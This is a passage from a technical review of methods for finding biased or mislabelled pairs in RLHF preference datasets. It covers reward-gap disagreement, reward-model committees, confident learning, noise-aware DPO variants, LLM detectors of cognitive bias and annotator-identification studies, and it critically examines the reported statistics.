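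Even a successful check concerns the trained model. It doesn't show that the feature influenced the annotators.

### Results on RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, but used only the discovery steps, to see whether they would transfer to preference data. They didn't test whether any reward model exploits the associations in the table, so these are only possible shortcuts.

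| Subset | Significant rules | Example | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejection | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal of a prompt about personal information | Being chosen | 161 |
| Maths | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Being chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Being chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejection | 2.0 |
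| Precise instructions | 0 | – | – | – |

The paper's main text attributes an odds ratio of 161 to "apologetic refusals", but its full list gives that value for the combination of a prompt about personal information and a refusal phrase. Apologetic language alone has an odds ratio of 25.5.

The exact odds ratio of 161 means little. The rule's precision was 1.00, so practically every response that matched it was a chosen one. When no rejected response matches a rule, calculating the odds ratio requires dividing by zero, so statisticians often add 0.5 to each count. Suppose 20 of 100 chosen responses match a rule and none of 300 rejected ones do. The corrected odds ratio is 153, but a single match among the rejected responses would reduce it to 51.

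This association is not necessarily a bias, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right response, and a safety benchmark should reward it. But a reward model could learn to favour the wording of a refusal even when the request is harmless.

In the ties subset, which has questions with several right answers, longer responses were more often rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava say this recovers the known link between length and reward, but it is the opposite of what Singhal and colleagues found, since the reward models they studied gave longer responses higher scores.

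### Meaning and surface form

An ICAI principle can refer to anything a language model can recognise in a text, including vagueness, friendliness or a one-sided argument. UNMASK can only use what a line of code can compute, such as lengths, particular words, formatting marks and combinations of these. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. For example, UNMASK can detect apologies by searching for "sorry", but it cannot determine whether an apology was appropriate.

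Code gives the same answer every time. Ravuru and Srivastava compared language models' answers with a program's on ten simple test features. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program on 99% of counting questions but only 85% of rules that combined conditions or included a negation. Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller model, agreed with it on 58% of the combined rules. Code is therefore the better choice for biases in length or formatting, and language models are better kept for biases that depend on meaning.

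### When no rule survives

None of UNMASK's 95 candidate rules was significant in the precise-instruction subset, which tests whether responses follow exact requirements. The subset could still be biased. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that it may have no surface patterns, or it may have patterns that their rules can't express.

A pattern can also cancel out across prompts. If one prompt asks for fewer than 50 words and another for at least 500, long responses will tend to lose on the first and win on the second. A rule based only on length would show no overall pattern. A rule that compared the response with the limit in its prompt might work, but GPT-4o would have to propose it.

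Small samples add to the problem. Suppose a subset has 150 chosen and 450 rejected responses, and a feature appears in 28% of the chosen ones and 20% of the rejected ones. The odds ratio is just above 1.5, enough to pass UNMASK's minimum. But in the 70% of the data used for the first test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time, so the program would drop the rule.

ICAI's principles showed no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities, but Findeis and colleagues warn against reading this as an absence of such bias. They attribute the lack of evidence to the small datasets and the method's focus on broadly applicable principles. To judge how much a negative result means, a developer could add a bias of known strength to the same data and check whether the method finds it.

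## Reward-model disagreement as a sign of wrong labels

A developer can also look for wrong labels without a trusted set or a list of rules, by training a reward model on the labels and flagging every pair in which the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Training fits the model to patterns that most of the labels share, so a label that contradicts the model may be a mistake. This reasoning is sound when mistakes are rare and scattered, but when many labels share a bias, the model learns the bias too, and the labels that contradict it can be the correct ones.

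### The reward gap

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, measured disagreement with a quantity that later work calls the reward gap:

reward gap = r(chosen response) − r(rejected response)

Ten reward models were trained on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order. For each pair, the gap (the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's) was averaged across the ten models to reduce the effect of random variation in training. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

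In one pair, a user asked for a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred a refusal to a reply that gave an address. The average gap was 9.16. In another pair, a user wanted a running routine and both replies just asked what kind. The gap there was 0.003.

To check whether negative gaps mark wrong labels, the researchers sorted a validation set by gap and had GPT-4 judge the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps. In the last group, GPT-4 usually agreed with the reward models instead of the annotator, which is good evidence of wrong labels, provided that GPT-4 doesn't share the reward models' biases.

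Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into ten slices by gap and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest slices did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those slices improved accuracy. This improvement is less informative than it looks, because flipping the labels was almost certain to help once the original models had done worse than guessing. The Bradley-Terry formula is symmetrical, so a model trained on reversed labels learns roughly the reversed scores, and an accuracy of 40% becomes about 60%.

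A reward model trained only on the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did worse than models trained on some of the lower slices. Its training loss quickly fell to zero, which the researchers attribute to simple surface patterns in those pairs. The labels that agree best with a model may be the ones that follow an easy rule, even if that rule is unrelated to quality.

### What a negative gap can mean

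Even a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would contradict many labels. If people would split 70 to 30 on a pair and the dataset contains one person's label, that label has a 30% chance of recording the minority choice, even if nobody made a mistake. Buying enough labels to estimate the split is expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that an estimate within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take up to 97 labels per pair.

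They also had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. In the 20% of pairs where a reward model's two scores were closest, GPT-4 often contradicted itself and agreed with the human label less than half the time. In the 20% where the scores were furthest apart, it agreed 83% of the time. So a slightly higher score for the rejected response is only weak evidence against the label, since the opposite label may be no more correct.

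Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, read a sample of HH-RLHF pairs and found six reasons for unreliable labels. Annotators made plain mistakes, answered questions of taste, used different criteria, or applied the same criterion with different thresholds. In other pairs, both responses were harmful, or both were wrong or irrelevant. Among pairs on which annotators disagreed, taste, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94% of cases. (Plain mistakes would rarely appear in that group, since careful readers would agree that the label was wrong.)

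Even the researchers' example of a plain mistake is arguable. They say the user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for "other activities", while the chosen response talks only about board games. But in the printed conversation, the user asks "Are there any others you'd recommend?", which could mean other board games.

Flipping the label helps only when the rejected response was the better one. If both responses explain how to cheat in an exam, the reversed label is as bad as the original.

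### Votes by outside reward models

The reward gap relies on models trained on the suspect labels. Yeh and colleagues proposed using a committee of public reward models from other developers instead. Yeh and Li (2025) tested this idea in *Clean First, Align Later* using PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods on four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains responses to harmful prompts.

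The committee consisted of six high-scoring public reward models. The majority rule counts a label as wrong if at least four of the six score the rejected response higher, and the unanimous rule requires all six. The benchmark also includes the reward gap averaged over eight models, GPT-4o as a judge, and methods that select pairs without using the labels, based on features such as prompt complexity. Some versions of the detectors remove the flagged pairs, and others flip their labels.

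After each cleaning, the researchers tuned Llama-3-8B by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A reward model from outside the committee then scored the tuned model's responses. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
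|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority of committee, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority of committee, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
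| Keep only complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected gave the best score on all four datasets. Flipping the same labels gave a lower score than no cleaning on three of the datasets, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the score. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Removal discards the pairs with poor prompts, while flipping keeps them and also reverses some correct labels.

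The gain from removal is fairly robust. Removal raised Llama-3-8B's score in 30 of 32 cases, which covered eight tuning algorithms on each of the four datasets. With four other language models, it raised the score in all eight tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. On those two datasets, the benefit may be specific to Llama-3-8B.

One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to explain. Removing the labels that the whole committee rejected cut the score from 6.318 to 3.273, but removing all the labels that a majority rejected, which include the first group, raised it to 8.478. The paper gives one figure per setting, without a margin of error, so chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason. Repeating those two runs would be an easy way to check.

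### Scores that don't measure detection

PrefCleanBench doesn't show how many of the flagged labels were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known right answers they can't calculate the share of bad labels that a method catches or the share of good ones that it flags. An improvement in the tuned model is only indirect evidence that a method finds wrong labels. The method in the last row of the table keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags and doesn't use the labels at all, but it still raised the scores on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

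The researchers also used reward models both to clean the labels and to score the results. If the committee removes the labels that contradict reward models' common preferences, the tuned model will produce responses that fit those preferences, and another reward model will probably score them highly whether or not people would. The researchers repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and removal by majority came first in six of eight comparisons. This evidence is only partly independent, because one of the two additional models belongs to the same family as a committee member.

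The results were less favourable when GPT-4o compared responses from models tuned on cleaned and uncleaned data. Removal by majority won or tied the largest share of comparisons only on HelpSteer2. Keeping complex prompts did so on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Because this measure counts ties as successes, a result above 50% doesn't prove that cleaning helped. If the cleaned version wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties 20%, it scores 60%.

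Yeh and Li argue that several judges are better than one because they are more likely to remove pairs in which both responses are harmful. They reason that a single judge has to choose one response and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee's votes split. But if six models voted on such a pair by independent coin tosses, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than a single judge. GPT-4o's scoring method may better explain the difference. It scores each response from 1 to 10, and the method keeps the label when the two scores are equal, which may often happen when both responses are harmful.

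### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) describes a general technique for finding label errors, which developers can apply with the open-source program Cleanlab. The technique starts with a classifier that gives each example a probability for every possible label. Ideally, each probability comes from a classifier that didn't train on that example, since a classifier can memorise wrong labels.

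Each label's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives that label on the examples that carry it. The simplest version flags an example when another label passes its threshold and the recorded label doesn't. If the average probability of "chosen" is 0.55 on responses labelled chosen, a response labelled rejected is suspect when the classifier gives "chosen" a probability of 0.60. The technique relies on how the probabilities rank, so a classifier that is too cautious overall can still be useful.

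Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Length bias breaks this assumption by making the chance of an error also depend on the lengths of the two responses.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five datasets. SHP is a collection of Reddit comments whose labels come from users' votes.

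| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues treat the last column as an estimate of how many labels are wrong. For HH-RLHF and SHP, it more likely reflects how hard the labels are to predict. If a classifier has learnt nothing, its probabilities vary around 0.5 regardless of the labels. Both thresholds are then about 0.5, so every example passes one of them, and about half pass the threshold for the label they don't have. The program therefore flags about 50% of the data, even if every label is correct. The SHP figure is close to 50%. The HH-RLHF figure is higher than the 13% and 33% that human reviewers judged wrong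 in the influence-function study's two random samples.

HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, half the number of samples in the table, so the researchers apparently classified each response separately. But whether a response is preferred depends on the one it was paired with, so nobody could reliably predict the label from the response alone. The labels used from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF are ratings of single responses for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. These are easier to predict, which may explain much of the difference between the datasets.

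A low figure doesn't show that labels are free of bias, either. Pan and colleagues use those three datasets as reliable ground truth because Cleanlab flags so little in them. If annotators had always rated longer responses higher, a classifier could predict the ratings from length, and Cleanlab would again flag very little.

### When most of the labels share a bias

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which the two responses are equally good, and annotators choose the longer one in 800. Without a length bias, they would have chosen it in about 500, so the bias changed about 300 of the labels.

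Reward models trained on these labels learn that the longer response wins 80% of the time, so they score it 1.39 higher. The reward gap is therefore +1.39 for the 800 labels that favour the longer response and −1.39 for the other 200. The detector flags those 200, none of which is due to length. Its AUC for finding the 300 biased labels is about 0.36, worse than guessing, because it never ranks a biased label as more suspicious than an unbiased one and at best ties them.

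Cleaning then makes the bias stronger. Removing the 200 flagged labels leaves only labels that favour the longer response, and flipping them makes all 1,000 favour it. Averaging over more models doesn't help, since each learns the same rule from the same labels, and their close agreement could falsely reassure the developer. Testing on new labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a model that always prefers the longer response matches 80% of them.

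The detector does better when the quality difference is large enough to outweigh the bias. In the next table, the length bias is the same, but the shorter response is better by an amount measured in log-odds.

| Advantage of the shorter response | Annotators who choose the longer one | Labels with a negative gap | Are the flagged labels wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | The 20% for the shorter one | No |
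| 1 | 60% | The 40% for the shorter one | No |
| 2 | 35% | The 35% for the longer one | Yes |

The detector flags exactly the annotators who picked the better response when the advantage is 1, but flags those who let length outweigh a clear difference in quality when it is 2. A developer who reads only the most extreme flags may therefore find many real mistakes and wrongly conclude that the method also works on closer pairs.

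If biased labels are a small minority, the reward model learns mostly from the other labels, and the detector can find some of the biased ones. Biased labels were a small minority in the influence-function study's planted-bias tests, but the reward model's confidence in a label, which is closely related to the reward gap, did only slightly better than guessing at finding them.

### When outside models escape the bias

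Outside reward models can catch a bias specific to one group of annotators or one set of instructions. The Chatbot Arena voters who penalized refusals are a likely example. All six members of the PrefCleanBench committee scored above 90% on the safety section of RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, so most would probably disagree with a vote for a dangerous answer over a refusal.

Outside reward models are much less useful against widespread preferences, such as a liking for length or confident wording. If they learnt from people or language models with the same preference, they will agree with the biased labels. The number of models then matters less than how different they are. Suppose each of six models wrongly rejects 30% of correct labels. If their errors are independent, at least four will reject a given correct label only 7% of the time. If they all make the same errors,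 the committee rejects 30% of correct labels, just like a single model. The PrefCleanBench committee lies between these extremes, with three models built on Gemma 2 and three on Llama 3.

A developer can check whether the reward models share a preference by comparing the flagged pairs with the full dataset. If the shorter response won in 45% of all pairs but in 70% of the flagged ones, the committee may be penalising brevity. The difference could also arise because annotators make more mistakes when they choose the shorter response, so someone should read a sample of those pairs before removing them.

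### Estimating correctness during training

Some newer methods estimate each label's chance of being correct while they tune the language model, rather than cleaning the data first. They adjust that label's effect on training accordingly.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the model's current prediction with an estimate of each annotator's reliability:

w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

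Here p is the model's probability that the chosen response is really better, η is the share of the annotator's labels that are correct, and w is the resulting chance that this label is correct. If p is 0.2, w is 69% for an annotator who is right 90% of the time and 27% for one who is right 60% of the time. Training pushes the model towards the recorded choice with weight w and towards the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. The method then sets each annotator's η to the average w of that person's labels and repeats the process.

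Cao and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this process finds each annotator's true reliability. One condition is that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, which isn't the case for a model trained on biased labels. The formula also gives each annotator the same error rate on every pair, which is wrong for an annotator who is accurate except when one response is much longer. In the 80/20 example, the model would learn to favour length, and annotators who chose the shorter response would look unreliable.

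*PLC-DPO* treats each label as clean, flipped or a tie, without estimating annotators' reliability. It measures how far tuning has shifted the language model towards the chosen response over the rejected one, and compares this shift with the average across recent pairs. A shift well above average suggests a clean label, one well below suggests a flipped label, and one near the average leaves it unclear which response is better. The method then reinforces clean labels, reverses flipped ones and weakens the effect of ties.

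Because the method compares each pair with an average, some pairs will look flipped even in perfect data. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, 16% of pairs lie more than one standard deviation below average. With equal starting weights and the simplest settings, the method would give each of these pairs a weight of at least 79% on "flipped". It limits these errors by starting with ordinary DPO and phasing in corrections, with the strongest corrections for the clearest cases. But ordinary DPO on biased labels first teaches the model the bias, so the later corrections can reverse the labels that oppose that bias.

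Both papers report that their methods produce better language models. Cao and colleagues found that RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, by up to 7.0 percentage points. *PLC-DPO* reports an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In the *PLC-DPO* tests, RE-PO lost to ordinary DPO on six of seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the larger models. Each team tested its own method against competitors, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

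These results provide little evidence about systematic bias. PLC-DPO separated wrong labels from right ones in a test that used random flips. Such errors are the easiest for a disagreement-based method to detect, because most labels stay correct and the errors follow no rule that a model could learn. RE-PO's error model likewise treats each annotator's mistakes as unrelated to the text. Pan and colleagues tested their training method with flips at fixed rates of 5 to 20%, which depended only on whether the original label was positive or negative. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern in the correct labels. A more relevant test would flip more and more labels towards the longer or more flattering response and record when each method starts to flag correct labels.

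## A language model as detector of cognitive bias

Language models that were not trained on the suspect labels can also detect bias, as GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro did for length bias and sycophancy in Min and colleagues' comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning. Its method keeps every label but gives the suspect ones less weight in reward model training.

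### Anchoring and the conjunction fallacy

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or idea that comes up. Suppose a prompt describes a heart failure patient with chest pain whose chart mentions asthma. One response blames the asthma, and the other recommends checking the heart. An annotator who fixes on the mention of asthma may choose the first.

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. In the best-known example, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

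Unlike a preference for longer answers, these choices are wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on taste.

### From a bias estimate to a weight

The method changes one number in the Bradley-Terry formula, the rationality parameter β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

A β of 1 gives the usual formula. Lowering β to 0.5 cuts the winning chance of a response with a lead of 2 from 88% to 73%, and with β at 0 the annotator is tossing a coin. Researchers usually give all feedback the same β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead let it vary with the type of feedback, such as comparisons or demonstrations, and *Relatively Rational* (2024) estimates it for each annotator. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each label:

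β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is the detector's estimated probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. For their larger dataset, the researchers used θ = 0.40 and k = 30, which gives these weights.

| Estimated chance of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 |

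When the reward model scores two responses equally, a label with a β of 0.05 pushes the scores apart one-twentieth as hard as a label with a β of 1. In practice, the method therefore gives almost no weight to any label whose D is well above 0.40.

The detector scores the response the annotator chose, given the prompt. A correct answer to the Linda question should get a low D and keep nearly full weight, even though the question is easy to get wrong. When the researchers based β on the question alone, the method stopped working. Correct and biased answers to the same question had equal weights, so the more common answer still prevailed.

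### The two datasets

BRU, the smaller dataset, comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A psychologist developed its 205 multiple-choice questions, which cover eight biases. One question on the conjunction fallacy asks whether eight-letter words ending in "-ness" are more common than eight-letter words whose sixth letter is "e". They can't be, because every word in the first group is also in the second.

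The larger dataset, CogBias, comes from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. It has 30,000 test cases for 30 biases, which GPT-4o created by filling in templates with details of management decisions. In one case, a marketing manager chooses what share of a budget to spend on social media. A second version adds a preliminary question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and found flaws in three. They asked others not to train models on the data. Horter and colleagues got special permission to do so and used 29 of the biases, leaving out stereotyping because they regard it as a social bias.

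Horter and colleagues ran their main experiments without human annotators. They turned each question into a preference pair with one correct and one biased response. To plant the bias, they included each pair four times, marking the biased response as preferred in three copies and the correct response in one.

### Detection accuracy

For BRU, the detector was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking. It gave the biased choice a higher D than the correct one in 98.0% of pairs, and in more than 93% of pairs for each of the eight biases. This result is less impressive because the questions closely follow famous examples from psychology, which were probably in the model's training data. Horter and colleagues also used a language model to pick out the biased response for each question, so the 98% partly measures agreement between two language models.

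For CogBias, the study used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023. The model received each pair of responses in both orders and labeled one as more biased. After the calibration described below, it was right in 82.2% of pairs. Accuracy was above 85% for 21 of the 29 biases but below 55%, close to guessing, for four. A stronger model would probably do better, but the study didn't test one on CogBias.

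### Effect on the tuned models

Horter and colleagues trained a reward model on the weighted labels, tuned a language model against it, and measured how often the tuned model answered held-out questions correctly. The next table gives the CogBias results for different shares of biased labels. Before tuning, the language model answered 42.4% correctly.

| Labels that favour the biased response | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β set by the detector |
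|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three in four labels were biased, the tuned model scored 49.2% on BRU with the detector and about 10% without it. The untuned model scored about 41%, but the test had only 21 questions, so the gain from 41% to 49.2% could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and random values. All did about as badly as a β of 1, as expected from the formula. Changing a fixed β rescales the scores without changing which response scores higher. For example, if annotators choose the biased response three times out of four, the best-fitting reward model scores it 1.1 higher than the other response when β is 1 and 2.2 higher when β is 0.5. Random values don't help either, because they are unrelated to which label is correct.

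The first row of the table shows that the improvement came from the detector. Each question had one label favoring each response, so the labels together gave no information about which was better. The tuned model's accuracy of 82.7% is almost the same as the detector's 82.2%, so the model had in effect learned to reproduce the detector's choices. Training on those choices alone, without the human labels, would therefore have been a more informative baseline. With three biased labels in four, that baseline might well have beaten 67.6%.

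The tuning doesn't seem to have damaged the model in other ways. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The procedure also worked on a second model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on CogBias rose from 45.8% to 60.0%.

### Inverting the detector

If a detector gives the biased choice the higher score in only 30% of pairs, reversing its answers makes it right in 70%. Horter and colleagues used 580 labelled examples, 20 for each bias in CogBias, to decide whether to reverse the detector's answers. They did not need this step for BRU.

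Inverting a raw detector's output helps only if the detector is wrong more than half the time. It does nothing for a detector at 50% accuracy, so accuracy stayed near chance for four biases. The paper reports accuracies only after calibration, so readers can't tell how many of the 29 biases needed inverting.

Twenty examples are enough to decide whether to invert the detector's answers when it is clearly right or clearly wrong. Suppose the rule is to invert them whenever it gets fewer than ten right. A detector with a true accuracy of 70% would be inverted by mistake less than 2% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 60% would be inverted about 13% of the time. Inverting the weaker detector would make it harmful, because its answers would then be wrong 60% of the time.

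Without labelled examples of a bias, a developer can't tell whether a detector is flagging the biased responses or the unbiased ones. Language models share many of the biases they would be used to detect. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models, so a detector might well rate the biased response as the sensible one. The method would then give biased labels more weight than correct ones, which could turn a mild bias in the dataset into a strong one.

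Calibration also requires knowing which bias each pair contains, because one bias may need inverting and another not. CogBias includes this information, but ordinary preference data doesn't. A language model could be used to identify the biases, but Zhong and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o on the BRU questions suggest that this would work for only some of them.

| Bias | GPT-4o named it exactly | Exactly, or by a synonym or broader category |
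|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost fallacy | 100% | 100% |
| Gambler's fallacy | 95% | 95% |
| Insensitivity to sample size | 90% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 83% | 83% |
| Anchoring | 65% | 65% |
| Regression fallacy | 46% | 46% |
| Base rate fallacy | 45% | 88% |
| Conjunction fallacy | 13% | 100% |

Horter and colleagues used labelled examples sorted by bias for calibration, and chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct from biased choices on validation data. These examples and the validation data amount to a trusted set, even though the detector itself had no extra training. The researchers nevertheless write that their system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias".

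### How accurate the detector has to be

The paper claims that "even coarse estimates of bias likelihood are sufficient". As evidence, the researchers added random noise to the CogBias scores until the detector's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and recalculated each β. The correct choice got more weight than the biased one when the detector ranked the pair correctly, and less when the detector was wrong. The average advantage was 1.84 times the average disadvantage without noise and still 1.12 times with the most noise, so the researchers concluded that the method tolerates errors.

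That conclusion goes too far, because they didn't train any reward models on the noisy weights. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct label needs more than three times the β of each biased label before the reward model scores the correct response higher. A ratio of averages doesn't show how often that happens.

The results for individual biases are better evidence, and they suggest that the detector's accuracy does matter. For the 21 biases that the detector got right more than 85% of the time, tuning with its weights raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. The exact value of D may not matter much, but the detector has to rank most pairs correctly for the bias in question.

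Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that even these four biases got no worse. However, they compared the tuned model with one that averaged 1.8% correct, so there was almost no room to get worse. If the earlier model's accuracy on these four biases was close to that average, the tuned model still gave the biased answer nearly every time, and a developer would have done better not to tune on those labels.

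### Textbook questions and ordinary feedback

It can be hard to say which answer is biased, even in datasets built to contain biases. One BRU question describes a company where 35% of employees are engineers and 65% are salespeople, and asks which department the winner of a technology innovation contest probably came from. The official answer is sales, and choosing engineering counts as the base rate fallacy. But if an engineer is more than about 1.9 times as likely as a salesperson to win such a contest, engineering is the better answer. Fifteen of the 20 anchoring questions are also a poor fit because they ask the reader to name the psychological effect in a story, and a wrong answer such as "conformity" is not an example of anchoring.

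CogBias has a more basic difficulty, which is that a single answer can't show anchoring. Malberg and colleagues measure anchoring by comparing a model's answers with and without the 87% question. Spending 80% of the budget isn't biased in itself, since the manager might have chosen that anyway. To make preference pairs, Horter and colleagues used the dataset's formula to label one option as least biased and another as most biased. Because the test questions come from the same templates as the training questions, a tuned model could also do well by learning a rule for each template, such as choosing the option furthest from the number mentioned. On 100 anchoring questions from CogBias, the model they tuned on BRU answered 44.3% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untuned model. That is some evidence of a more general skill, but the tuned model still chose the biased answer more than half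 the time.

Ordinary prompts rarely contain a trap of this kind, and the cause of a bias may lie outside the text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes anchoring in annotators who can see other people's preferences or a system's prediction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the order in which people see things may also influence them. A detector given only the prompt, the responses and the label lacks information about what else was on the annotator's screen.

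There is also little direct evidence of how much cognitive biases affect ordinary labels. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey in which people scored pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across two such pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one. They also report that only about 13% of participants shifted by 15 points or more on any pair, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average. The survey suggests that wording can matter, but it is too small to show how often.

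The settings that worked on CogBias could harm training on ordinary data. The Mistral detector has to pick the more biased of two responses, even if neither is biased. If it favors neither, D is 0.5 and the label's β is 0.05, so the method would nearly discard the many ordinary pairs that contain no cognitive bias. A developer would have to choose k and θ again, using pairs with known right answers.

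A more realistic test would use real annotators. Researchers could show one group ordinary preference pairs along with another person's choice, show a second group the same pairs without it, and measure how much their labels differ. They could then check whether the detector gives higher scores to the choices that were more common in the first group. If it doesn't, its accuracy on questions like the Linda problem is weak evidence that it would work on preference data.

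## Detecting bias in particular annotators

A single label rarely shows that an annotator is biased, but the annotator's whole record might. Someone may have a reason to pick the longer of two equally good responses once, but doing so in 90 pairs out of 100 probably reflects a habit. Weaker habits are hard to distinguish from chance. If 1,000 annotators with no length bias each labelled 100 such pairs, about 28 of them would pick the longer response at least 60 times by chance. A detector therefore has to separate real differences between annotators from the random variation in small records.

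### Recognising who wrote an example

Researchers first studied this problem in text labelling. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether a model could recognise which crowdworker had written an example in MNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few workers had written most of the questions in the two question-answering datasets, and one person had written 24% of OpenBookQA.

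The researchers trained BERT to identify the author of each example as one of the five most productive workers or "other". They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA worker. It was below 0.5 on MNLI, where 380 workers had written about 400,000 examples.

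The researchers also checked whether annotators' styles affected the model's performance, since a recognisable style isn't in itself a bias. Telling the model who had written each question raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. When they tested it on groups of five annotators whose questions it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size.

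Those workers might simply have written harder questions. To test this, the researchers moved 10 to 30% of each of the most productive workers' examples into the training data, one worker at a time. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets, so difficulty can't explain most of the gap. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

Preference annotators leave much less to analyse. They usually choose between texts that language models wrote, so each judgement adds only one choice to their record. If they also write the prompts, a model might recognise them by their favourite topics, but that wouldn't show how they judge.

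The test on unseen workers is still useful. A developer can train a reward model on some annotators' labels and test it on labels from other annotators. If accuracy is much lower than on a random split, the reward model has probably learnt habits specific to the first group. The test doesn't identify those habits, and a bias that everyone shares would cause no drop.

### Comparing groups of annotators

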